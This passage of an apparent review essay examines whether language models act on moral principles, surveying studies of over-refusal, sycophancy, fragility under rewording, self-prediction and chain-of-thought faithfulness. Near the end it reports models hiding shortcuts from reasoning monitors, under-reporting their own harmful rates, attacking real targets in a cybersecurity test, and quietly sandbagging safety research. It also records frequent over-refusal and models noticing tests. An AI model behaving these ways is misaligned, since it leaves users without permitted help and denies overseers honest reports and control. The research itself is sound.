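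Some models are rigid and respond in much the same way whether or not they should refuse. Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026) describes an experiment in which users asked for help getting around a rule. Some of the rules were unjust or absurd, while in the control cases a refusal was clearly right. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both. xAI's Grok was just as undiscriminating, but it erred by helping with many obviously harmful requests. Claude and Gemini did noticeably better, though every model refused too often.

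### Moral performance and moral competence

Most tests of moral judgment consist of separate cases, each with an approved answer, so they yield neither score. They measure what Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in February 2026, call moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs. Moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* explains, the contrast comes from Chomsky, who used competence to mean a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and performance to mean her use of it on a given occasion. A tired speaker performs worse than her competence allows, whereas the worry with language models is that they perform better than their competence would explain.

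Haas and colleagues' facsimile problem is the main reason for this worry. A language model's design does not guarantee that the process producing a moral verdict resembles the reasoning the verdict appears to express. A model trained on the standard dilemmas and decades of commentary on them could give an excellent answer by reproducing the commentary.

UAB Reporter (2026), a university magazine, describes the proposed remedies with help from Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the paper. Researchers should write questions that are new to the models and designed so that a model can't pass by predicting what people want to hear. One of the paper's examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Researchers should also vary the wording and format of each scenario. Most importantly, they should build scenarios with replaceable parts, some morally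 relevant and some not. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues want both adversarial and confirmatory evaluations, and swaps like these can be used for either.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) applies the idea to arguments by challenging particular steps in a model's argument, in the expectation that a facsimile will fail. The challenges are the critical questions that argumentation theorists associate with each type of argument. But a model may have learned the usual replies to these questions as well as the usual arguments, whereas changes to the facts of the case are harder to prepare for.

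On the robustness reading, an imitation of principled reasoning that passed every behavioural test would be principled reasoning. The practical question is how close actual models come to passing them all.

### Repetition, rewording and distraction

A model may give different verdicts on the same case because it samples its words at random. Researchers have to measure this variation before they can attribute a change of verdict to a change of wording.

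Some models reliably give the same answer when asked the same question again. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 12 models 50 clinical dilemmas, ten times each. Every dilemma offered two medically defensible recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient against his will or discharging him. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas. Twenty-five physicians answered each dilemma once, and in 24 of the 50, no more than 70% of them agreed on a recommendation.

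This doesn't make the models more principled than the physicians. Each physician may have been consistent while disagreeing with colleagues about how much a patient's wishes should count against the patient's safety. A fixed habit can also produce answers as consistent as those a principle produces. The models were no more hesitant about the dilemmas that most divided the physicians, which would be odd if hesitation reflected how closely the considerations were balanced.

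Rewording is a harder test, and older models often failed it. Oh and Demberg's *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) was among the studies that raised concern about how changes as slight as new labels for the options affect a model's answers to moral dilemmas. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a short open reply.

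A larger study, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), tested how several kinds of rewording affect the verdicts of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. It used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Deleting a sentence, or adding or changing a trivial detail, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. That is mostly noise, since the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of the unaltered posts. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. The way of asking mattered even more. When the researchers varied where the instructions appeared and whether the explanation came before the verdict, the verdicts on the same quarrel agreed only 67.6% of the time.

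For these models, then, a stability score of about 92% for small edits would be accurate but quite misleading. The score covers only the kind of change tested, and the harmless-looking edits that are easiest for researchers to make may also be the least likely to affect a model's output.

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested emotional distractions by placing a short unrelated story, for example about a foul smell, before a choice such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant stories made every model less likely to follow the moral rule at stake. In Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, the average probability of following the rule fell by more than 30%, even though the right choice was obvious. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, changed much less, and the stories usually made no significant difference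 to its judgments of other people's conduct.

Distractions seem to have little effect on more recent models' ability to recognise what matters. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight such models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then added some of the same distracting stories, irrelevant details, or an unrelated chat before the case. They used a separate network to convert each list into a vector, so that lists with similar meanings had a cosine similarity close to 1. The average similarity between lists for the plain and cluttered versions of a case was 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. In several conditions, clutter lowered the similarity for a model with only half a billion weights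 to about the level of unrelated cases.

Kilov and colleagues warn that a model could look stable by giving the same generic list every time. Their floor largely rules this out for the eight models, because generic lists would have been just as similar for unrelated cases. A more serious limitation is that a model can list a feature without basing its verdict on it. The clutter also often changed how many features the models listed. They may only have divided the same considerations more or less finely, but a measure of overall similarity could miss the loss of one decisive item from a list of ten.

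### When the rule changes and when only the stakes do

Professional ethics is a good domain for measuring both scores, because written codes specify which differences matter. A doctor may sometimes withhold information if disclosing it would itself cause the patient serious harm. A lawyer may not knowingly mislead a court, even to protect a client. Both rules concern honesty, but a model that applied one profession's rule to the other would make mistakes.

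*ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) uses 24 professional and regulatory documents as the basis for 107 scenarios about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. Some scenarios test a profession's ordinary rule, and others test a recognised exception to it. Twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, responded to the scenarios, and a panel of three language models assessed their answers. On average, 95.9% of the recommended actions matched the professional standard.

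The reasons varied much more. Gemma 2 27B cited the correct professional framework in 25.6% of its answers, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so in 76.9%. Answers that didn't cite the framework could still be right for a principled reason. Across all the models, 42.1% of the justifications appealed to a general value, such as honesty, without tying it to the profession. A nurse who admits an error because patients deserve the truth is acting on a principle, even if she can't cite her code of conduct. The percentages also depend on the judge. One of the three judges found the correct framework in only 28.9% of answers overall, while the other two found it in about half. A stated reason also may not be what produced the action, which would need separate tests to check.

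A second set of 144 scenarios shows more about stability. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi wrote low-stakes and high-stakes versions of the same situation and made sure that neither crossed a threshold at which the professional rule would change, so the appropriate action was the same in both. The models chose it 93.7% of the time when the stakes were high and 83.4% when they were low. Naming the profession instead of leaving the model to infer it made hardly any difference (89.1% against 88.1%).

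Despite the high average, models failed badly in some scenarios. When honesty required a doctor to tell a patient something, Llama 3.1 70B gave the right answer every time at high stakes but only 8.8% of the time at low stakes. Gemma 3 27B showed the opposite pattern on medical confidentiality, keeping the patient's secret in 92.5% of its low-stakes answers but only 30% of its high-stakes ones. A single habit, disclosing more as the situation becomes more serious, would explain both results, since it leads to the right answer in a serious case about honesty but the wrong one in a serious case about confidentiality. In these cases, the habit describes the two models' behavior better than either professional principle does. In most scenarios, though, the habit and the principles agree, and the success rate stays high.

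### Pressure and argument

After a refusal, the shop owner might reply, "Come on, every shop does this," or she might explain that the page sits behind a staff login and no customer will ever see it. Only the second reply, if true, bears on whether the text will mislead buyers. An assistant that follows its principle should keep refusing after the first reply and reconsider after the second, so these conversations test both stability and responsiveness.

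*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) states the two requirements formally. Write $V(q,e,p)$ for the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers to a question $q$. Here $e$ is the evidence in the context, and $p$ is how strongly someone claiming authority presses for an answer, with 0 for no pressure. The model is pressure-independent if

$$V(q,e,p)=V(q,e,0)$$

for every level of pressure. It is evidence-responsive if different evidence $e'$ leads to different probabilities under the same pressure:

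$$V(q,e,p)\neq V(q,e',p)$$

A rigid refuser meets the first condition but fails the second. The second is still fairly easy to meet, because any difference between the two distributions satisfies it, including a change in the wrong direction. The responsiveness score counts only correct changes.

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models respond differently to pressure towards right and wrong answers. They asked nine models, including GPT-4o, questions with two possible answers, then repeated each question with a claim, given without any argument, that experts or most people favoured one answer. Sometimes this was the answer that the benchmark counted as correct, and sometimes it was the other one. On factual questions, the models corrected 40% of their wrong answers after a helpful claim and abandoned 32% of their right ones after a misleading claim.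 On moral questions, both figures were about 37%. Kim and Flanigan concluded that models follow moral pressure regardless of which answer it favours.

Their baseline undermines that conclusion. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers 50.3% of the time, which is about chance. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's labels, "helpful" and "misleading" claims differ only in label, since both contradict its first answer. It will then give way to both equally often, however well it can tell good moral advice from bad. The experiment does show that a bare appeal to experts or to the majority often changed these models' moral answers. It can't show that the models were insensitive to whether a claim was helpful or misleading, and most of them are now old.

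Pressure without argument may also carry information. On a question of chemistry, "most experts say B" is a good reason to reconsider. It is a much weaker reason on a question of conduct, where listeners can often examine the considerations themselves and people dispute whether moral experts exist. "Every shop does this" is weaker still, because a dishonest practice can be universal.

It is fairly easy to make models resist pressure, but harder to make them resist it selectively. Shapira and colleagues tried system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that warned models against deferring to the user. The models then deferred less to the user, but they also became less likely to accept what an expert, a textbook or a search tool told them. The two declines were closely correlated (0.87 among the frontier models). In open models, the researchers deleted a tiny set of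 weights that supported deference. This left most of the models' other abilities intact but again weakened their response to corrections from reliable sources. Both interventions raised the stability score but lowered the responsiveness score, moving the models towards the rigid refuser.

The audience can also influence a model's answer. It made little difference to the factual answers that Shapira and colleagues studied, but moral verdicts may be more sensitive. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares seven models' independent judgments of people's actions and opinions with what the models told the person concerned. Models that disagreed with someone in the independent judgment often moved to partial agreement in the reply, but rarely to full agreement. Some of this may be tact, as when a friend who thinks you behaved badly begins with what you did right.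 It becomes a failure of stability when the softened reply would lead the user to a different conclusion than the independent judgment would.

Other experiments keep the view the same and change who is said to hold it. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had models rate moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then told them that a different rating had been given earlier by the model itself, the user or another AI. The rating generally influenced the models more when they were told it was their own. The dilemma was the same, so this is clearly a failure of stability, although people also tend to defend positions they think they have committed themselves to. In a separate experiment with real arguments, the models moved 30% to 50% of the way towards a view one or two points from their own, but only 7% to 24% of the way towards a view at least four points away. Wang and Koch checked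 that the arguments for the more distant views were not simply worse. It is less clear that this is a fault, because a cautious reasoner might reasonably want better arguments before making a bigger change.

### Who decides what is relevant

Calculating either score requires deciding which features are relevant, and that is itself a moral question. When Shaw and colleagues chose their distracting stories, they left out the death of a family member because grief might excuse someone from ordinary duties. The retold Reddit posts raise a similar doubt. A first-person post is one party's account of a quarrel, while a third-person narrative may read as an impartial report, so a judge could reasonably trust the narrative more. If so, some verdicts that changed after a retelling were proper responses to a relevant change.

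The two scores measure how closely a model's verdicts follow a stated principle. They are not meant to show that the model's principles are good, so the objection is not decisive. A shopkeeper who cares only about profit could score 100% on both when judged by the principle of maximising profit. Critics who called her principle bad would still be accepting that she has one.

Researchers can therefore score the same verdicts under rival principles and see which fits best. Llama 3.1 70B looks erratic under the principle that doctors must always be candid, but much steadier under the principle that they must disclose serious matters and may keep quiet about minor ones. The comparison is informative only if the researchers choose the principles before they see the verdicts. Otherwise they could give any system a perfect score by declaring that whatever changed its verdicts was relevant. People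 who disagree about whether grief or first-person testimony is relevant can still agree that the name of a face cream has no bearing on whether a fake review deceives anyone.

### What a finite test can establish

Suppose an assistant responds correctly to all 100 relevant changes. If its true failure rate were 3%, the chance of a perfect score would be $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%. A perfect score is therefore decent evidence that the rate is below 3%, but not that it is zero. This holds only for cases drawn from the same source as the test. How an assistant handles a hundred polite requests for reviews is little guide to how it will handle a request from a colleague's software agent at the end of a long project, or one made after many contrary examples have accumulated in the context.

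Test cases may also be in the training data. Researchers can reduce this risk by generating new cases, as Kilov and colleagues did, or by collecting recent ones, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did. But a model might still recognise a new case as a test. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave models dilemmas in which a person's demographic group should make no difference. One version named the group outright, as fairness tests usually do, and another left the model to infer it. Harmful decisions were 4.4 percentage points more common in the second version, even when the models inferred the group correctly. The models had apparently learned to be careful when a case looked like a fairness test, which is itself an irrelevant feature.

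Distance from the training data seems to matter more generally. Lazar and two colleagues wrote 100 series of seven statements in which some good or bad feature increased step by step, and had models choose between each statement and a fixed set of alternatives. A model with coherent preferences should favour a statement more often as its good feature increases. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a base model. They did better on topics closer to their alignment training. Lazar suspects that the assistant's character may not extend far beyond the kinds of case that shaped it, but has not yet tested this directly. A robustness score should therefore come with a description of the cases tested, which should preferably include some that the developers did not anticipate.

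### Failures in people, and differences of degree

People fail such tests too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made passers-by more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Critics have questioned some of this research, but few would deny that hunger, haste and flattery sometimes affect people's judgments. If any such influence showed that a system had no principles, we would have to conclude that almost no one has principles either.

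Models that fail no more often than people do may still not be good enough. Lazar points out that society can tolerate a good deal of individual incoherence because institutions hold people to account and other people enforce norms informally. Models may lack equivalent support. Chandak and colleagues add that a single model advising very many patients would apply its particular priorities to all of them, whereas physicians' priorities vary. These are reasons to demand more of a model before relying on it, but they have no bearing on whether a given verdict was principled.

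Robustness comes in degrees, and because it is measured with two scores, some systems can't be clearly ranked. The principled system, at 96% for stability and 91% for responsiveness, is ahead of the echoing system on both. It is harder to rank against a system at 99% for stability and 85% for responsiveness. The answer may depend on whether one is more worried about an assistant that flattery can sway or one that misses a legitimate exception.

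The scores can also change within a single conversation. An assistant might score 96% and 91% on requests at turn 2, but 60% and 50% on the same requests after ten turns of cheerful marketing talk. Judged by robustness, its reasoning would be fairly principled at the start of the conversation but much less so by the time the owner asked for testimonials.

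## Whether stated principles predict and produce what a model does

In the robustness tests, researchers choose a principle and check how closely a model's verdicts follow it. Assistants also state principles, and people would like to use those statements to predict what the assistants will do. If the shop owner's assistant says that it won't help to mislead buyers, she may reasonably expect it to turn down the testimonials. On the pattern reading, a principle is real if it describes and predicts conduct well, so the principles that models state should meet the same standard. Different experiments are needed to show whether stating a principle, or reasoning from it in writing, helps to produce the verdict.

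### Patterns, noise and bets

The best-known defence of this approach is the philosopher Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991). It is about beliefs, but it begins with a simpler case, a frame of 900 dots printed as alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, with some random errors. Sending the frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, sending "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions takes far fewer bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the dot-by-dot list. As the number of errors rises, the list of exceptions grows until using the pattern no longer saves any bits.

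An assistant's principle can pass or fail the same test. In an invented example, an assistant has responded to 1,000 requests for marketing copy, and someone who has the requests wants to know which ones it declined. The principle against misleading buyers mispredicts 30 of the decisions, and a rule about the word "fake" mispredicts 120. Stating either one takes about five bits per character, and listing its exceptions takes as many bits as are needed to pick them out of the 1,000. With these figures, the principle gives a much shorter description of the decisions than the rule does.

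| Description of the verdicts | Bits for the rule | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of all 1,000 verdicts | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| "decline if the request says fake" | 160 | 525 | 685 |
| "decline if the text would mislead buyers" | 200 | 191 | 391 |

Adding "or invented" could improve the keyword rule. The extra words lengthen it by 60 bits, so they are worth including only if they remove about 20 exceptions. The pattern reading requires brevity as well as accuracy because a rule with enough clauses can fit any record.

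The principle is short only for a reader who already knows what misleads people. Dennett accepts that observers notice the patterns that suit their senses and knowledge, as chess experts see at a glance what novices miss. But he thinks the patterns are there whether or not anybody notices them. Under his betting test, someone who bets on the assistant's next verdict, and allows for the principle's 3% error rate when judging the odds, should make money. Astrologers also find patterns in events, but Dennett says people have got rich from those "only by selling the patterns to others".

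The pattern need not come from a single process. Dennett points out that regular data can come from a tidy process with errors added, or from a messy one whose many small effects happen to approximate something tidy. Describing both in the same way is often sensible. An assistant with separate habits for reviews, endorsements and forum software could therefore have a real principle against misleading buyers.

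He also accepts that two people might interpret the same woman differently, each predict her behaviour well over many years, and still disagree about a major decision of hers, with no deeper fact to show whose interpretation is correct. Similarly, "it avoids misleading buyers" and "it avoids text that might bring complaints" could each predict 97% of an assistant's verdicts and go wrong on different requests. On the pattern reading, both principles would be real. Someone who holds the mechanism reading would expect experiments on the model's internals to support one over the other.

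### The objection that patterns are too cheap

Chalmers argues that users talk to quasi-agents, which have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if an observer can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. The term leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a genuine belief, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains. One could speak of quasi-principles in the same way.

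Chalmers admits that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them about the shape of the flat. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks the standard is too easy to meet to be of much help. By this standard, even ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, quasi-desired to know more about its users. Congdon adds that a model's quasi-beliefs change at once when a user asks it to play a villain. In his view, something that a single prompt can invert is a prediction tied to its context and shouldn't be called a psychological state.

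*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a fix for the first complaint, which thermostats illustrate. Its "unity condition" allows talk of beliefs and wants only where such talk unites episodes that otherwise have little in common. A thermostat's responses to cold already have a simple mechanical description, so saying that it wants warmth unites nothing. A principle against deception could unite an assistant's refusals to write fake reviews, invent endorsements and build deceptive forum software, because those requests may share no wording. If every request it had declined contained the word "fake", the principle would add nothing, and a keyword rule would describe the refusals more briefly.

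A model that plays a villain when asked is a harder case. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) likewise attributes beliefs to a system to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour. But it warns that context easily changes a language model's beliefs, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. The principle could reasonably be said to hold only within a stated range, such as conversations in which nobody has asked for a different character, but each restriction makes the description longer. If every third conversation required a new restriction, the description would soon be no shorter than a list of the model's verdicts. We can therefore test whether we are ascribing a principle to an assistant too easily by measuring how much shorter the description is than the list.

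*From cacophony to hierarchy* raises a problem similar to the facsimile problem, but about signs of consciousness. Imitation competes with other explanations of what a language model does, but not of what an animal in pain does. The pattern reading is compatible with imitation, provided that the model imitates what principled people do as well as how they talk, which is probably easier to imitate.

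### How well models predict their own behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to forecast their own behavior and compared the forecasts with what the models did. The nine evaluations covered behaviors such as giving way to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking a policy while acting as an agent. Each evaluation has many conditions. In the pushback evaluation, each condition is an academic subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject when the user objects. The researchers tested six small and medium-sized models, as well as three frontier models that they ran both with and without written reasoning.

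Each forecast's score is its correlation with the measured rates across conditions. A score of 1 means the forecast tracks the rates perfectly, and a score of 0 means it doesn't track them at all. The table gives averages over models and evaluations.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
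| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its answers about AI agents in general, and less well than other models' descriptions of themselves. When a model was shown the exact questions, its forecasts scored 0.27 against its own behaviour and 0.25 against other models' behaviour. Access to its own record didn't give a model an advantage either. Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same record as an outside analyst, forecast the model's behaviour better than the model itself did (0.28 against 0.19).

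A generic answer needn't be wrong. An accountant who recites her profession's code may describe herself and her colleagues equally accurately, and if all assistants shared the same principles, a description of assistants in general would fit each of them. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each behaviour was specific to a model. If $r$ is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average of the others, and $c$ is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows, the specific share is

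$$1-\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

With $r=0.6$ and $c=0.9$, for example, it is 56%. The real figures ran from about 4% in a test of knowledge to about 97% in tests of how agents follow a company's policy. So models did have tendencies of their own to report in the policy tests, yet their forecasts there were still poor. (These forecasts were also the most difficult, because the model saw only the opening of a long interaction.)

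The correlation of 0.04 understates how well models can predict their own behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give way to pushback in any subject, and a constant prediction scores zero because it can't rank the subjects. When models had to choose which of two situations would produce more of a behaviour, the correlation rose to 0.22. Some of the failure therefore seems to be under-reporting. Where a high rate would be harmful, models estimated their own rates to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

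The frontier models' direct reports were not significantly better than the small models'. Training a model on a record of its own behaviour improved its forecasts on similar questions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the forecasts partly described how the model behaved before training.

So if the shop owner asks her assistant whether it would ever write misleading testimonials, its "no" is mostly a guess about how assistants in general behave, biased in its own favour. However, these forecasts were about how often something happens. A model might misjudge its rates and still correctly report which considerations it acts on, just as a person may underestimate how often she loses her temper but know what provokes her.

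### Stated values and the advice that follows

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) examined the values models state and the values their advice reflects, using 4,941 dilemmas in which someone asks for guidance. For each dilemma, a model first said whether advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. In separate runs, the model advised the person, either immediately or after writing out four steps of reasoning. Two other language models judged which values the advice supported or opposed.

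The researchers scored how well stated values matched advice on a 0-to-1 measure that gives the three labels equal weight. On 500 of the dilemmas, random labels would have scored about 0.3.

| Model | Advice given at once | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

All four models did better than chance, but reasoning lowered the match in three of them. Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, the appearance of principled reasoning without matching conduct. Values such as achievement, power and stimulation often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its advice.

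The low scores probably exaggerate the gap, because advice that doesn't address a value counts as neutral towards it. A model that endorsed six values and then wrote a short, sensible reply about two of them would lose marks on the other four, even though it contradicted none of them. The judging models also agreed with human annotators only fairly well.

The fall after reasoning is harder to attribute to the scoring, which was the same in both conditions, but it isn't necessarily a failure of principle. Someone who considers her friend's ambition, decides that it is irrelevant and doesn't mention it has deliberated properly. If reasoning changes the advice, the hasty list of values may be what was mistaken. Calling the result pseudo-deliberation would require knowing that the advice was worse by the standard the model reached after reasoning, but the study compares it with the standard the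 model gave beforehand. Four steps written on request also differ from the long reasoning that reward training develops in current models. The results do show that a model's list of values is a weak guide to its advice, and that asking it to reason first doesn't reliably make the list a better guide.

### Training statements and conduct to agree

Ordinary training scores what a model says about itself separately from what it does, so nothing pushes the two to match. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to make them match. The model states a rule in one conversation and answers a relevant request in another, where it can't see the rule. A scorer rates how well the rule predicts the answer, and training rewards the model for higher ratings. The training can change either the rules to fit the conduct (explanation training) or the conduct to fit the rules (behaviour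 training).

The first experiment trained a model to produce tosses for 100 named coins, each with a known bias. The model's tosses came up heads about as often as they should for each coin, but it couldn't state a coin's bias unless the training had included that figure. Explanation training on 40 of the coins taught it to report its own tendencies, and the skill carried over to ten coins left out of this training. For those ten, the fit between reported and actual bias rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. A model trained directly on the true biases of the 40 coins reached 0.62. So a model can act on a regularity that it can't state, and can later learn to state it from its own behaviour.

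The other domain was requests that an assistant might refuse. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the rule that it would not respond to requests involving cultural stereotypes or discrimination, but then wrote an argument for ignoring non-western thinkers. To test the rules, Pres and colleagues used a Gemini model to invent requests that Llama should refuse under them. Llama refused 36% of these before explanation training and 92% after. When the rules implied that it would help, it nearly always did.

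Behaviour training cut the success rate of harmful requests on a standard safety test from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. The rules remained as vague as before. A separate model predicted Llama's responses slightly less well when given the rules than without them.

A model can easily state principles that agree with its behaviour but are too vague to be useful. Models tended to drift towards reporting that they followed the principle "be safe", which may be true by the model's own understanding of safety but doesn't help predict what it will refuse. The researchers addressed this partly by using a jury of judges with conflicting ethical outlooks, who will disagree about how to apply a vague rule but should agree on a precise one. By the brevity test, "be safe" is a poor principle because it removes almost none of the exceptions, even though it takes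 few bits to state.

Explanation training produces a short statement that predicts a model's conduct well, which is what the pattern reading requires. But it does this by correcting the statement, so in Quine's terms the improved rule fits the model's behaviour and needn't guide it. Pres and colleagues make the same point with the example of a model that refuses if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". That rule would be an excellent explanation if it were accurate, but it would not be a good principle for an assistant.

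Behaviour training comes closer to making the stated rule guide the model, because the rule affects the reward and so helps shape later answers. But a control casts doubt on how much the rule contributed. Llama did slightly better on requests invented by Gemini when the judge in training saw no rules than when it scored answers against Llama's stated rules. Most of the training's effect may have come from the judge's general standards of good conduct.

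### Removing and replacing the reasoning

In these three studies, the model states its principles in one conversation and acts in another, except for the four steps of reasoning before advice. Many current models write at length before they answer, and a principle stated in that text could directly affect the answer. Researchers can test whether the text affects the answer by deleting, corrupting or replacing it.

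Quanta Magazine describes several experiments of this kind. In 2025, Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model's performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. Even a model trained only on correct reasoning sometimes reached the right solution through invalid steps. In 2024, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could replace readable reasoning. In 2025, a group at Northeastern University and Berkeley studied open reasoning models on mathematics questions and found that between 30% and 60% of the written steps had minimal effect on the answer. Performance barely fell when the researchers removed half of them.

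Kambhampati thinks such results support his view that the text only helps the model retrieve what it has learned, and that the text's meaning is incidental. He also thinks that, given how models learn, describing each step correctly before solving a problem would be much harder than guessing the solution.

Bubeck, who thinks the models reason much as people do, told the magazine that anyone could see this by reading the chain of thought OpenAI released for its proof about unit distances. The released text was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Even the original wouldn't be enough, because reading a chain of thought can show that the steps make sense but not that the answer depended on them. Bubeck has a stronger case that some of the evidence is out of date. He attributes one well-known critical result, from Apple, to a quirk of training in models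 that are now obsolete. Outsiders mostly test smaller open models because the leading companies don't publish their models' raw reasoning, so their findings may not hold for the strongest models.

The experiments support less than either man suggests. Dots give a network extra computation before it answers, so the experiments with dots show that a model can sometimes do without meaningful text. Such text may still affect the answer when a model does write it. Deleting single steps can also mislead. If an assistant writes that buyers would take the testimonials for real, and repeats the point two sentences later, deleting either sentence may not change the answer, although deleting both would. Redundancy can't fully explain why models could do without half of their steps, unless they repeat themselves a great deal. In the coin-tossing experiments of Li, Wu and colleagues, the answers did depend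 on the totals that the models had written.

None of these studies altered a moral principle, but the same method would work. At turn 12, the assistant might write, "The page goes live on Friday, so buyers would think these were real customers. I should decline." Researchers could cut the remark about buyers, or replace it with one about the owner's deadline, and let the model continue. If it then wrote the testimonials, the remark had helped produce the refusal. If it still declined, the remark was unnecessary, though the interests of buyers might have affected the verdict before the model wrote anything. Editing the text can therefore show that a stated principle had an effect, but it can't rule out an effect from an unstated one.

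### When training acts on the reasoning itself

Written reasoning is better evidence when nobody has trained the model to make it look good. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning model, told Quanta Magazine he doubted that reward training encourages models to report their reasoning faithfully. Training that directly targets the written reasoning can make it less faithful, as Google discovered by accident.

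Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run with a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task as intended. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement, much of it because the model had stopped mentioning shortcuts it still took. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

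Rewarding good sentiments could presumably go wrong in the same way. If developers rewarded every mention of misled buyers, the assistant would mention them more often. Its remark that fake reviews harm buyers would then be even weaker evidence than a remark it had picked up from its training data.

### Saying without doing, and doing without saying

A model can state a principle without following it, and it can apparently base its work on a consideration it doesn't state. Two incidents from 2026 are nearly pure examples.

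In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken potentially harmful action against real people and organisations. The tests were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off. For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, the institute replayed the scenario with the model involved, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. When researchers asked the model separately about this kind of attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. Yet telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks.

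Whether the victim is real is about as relevant as a feature can be, so this is a plain failure of responsiveness. In the replays where the model could say what was wrong with the act, it didn't lack the knowledge. Doubt about whether the target was real might explain why attacks fell less than they should have, but they didn't fall at all. More likely, a direct question about harm prompts a moral assessment, while a long technical task keeps the model focused on the goal without prompting one. On the mechanism reading, the model might still have a process that recognises harm, but this task failed to engage it or something else outweighed it. On the pattern reading, the model's statements describe what it says about attacks much better than what it does when carrying out a task.

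Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. They also more often said they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from concern for the victim.

OpenAI reported a contrasting case in November 2026. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* describes how its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as capabilities research and about 10% when it was described as safety research. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring.

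If the doubts did reduce the effort, a moral consideration was shaping the model's conduct without the user being able to tell from its replies. That would be the kind of influence the mechanism reading is concerned with, but a poor example of principled conduct, since an honest assistant would have declined or said that it was holding back. However, the evidence is an association, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The gap grew during reward training, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially none. Some feature of that training may have both lowered the quality of the work and encouraged the doubts, without the doubts affecting the work.

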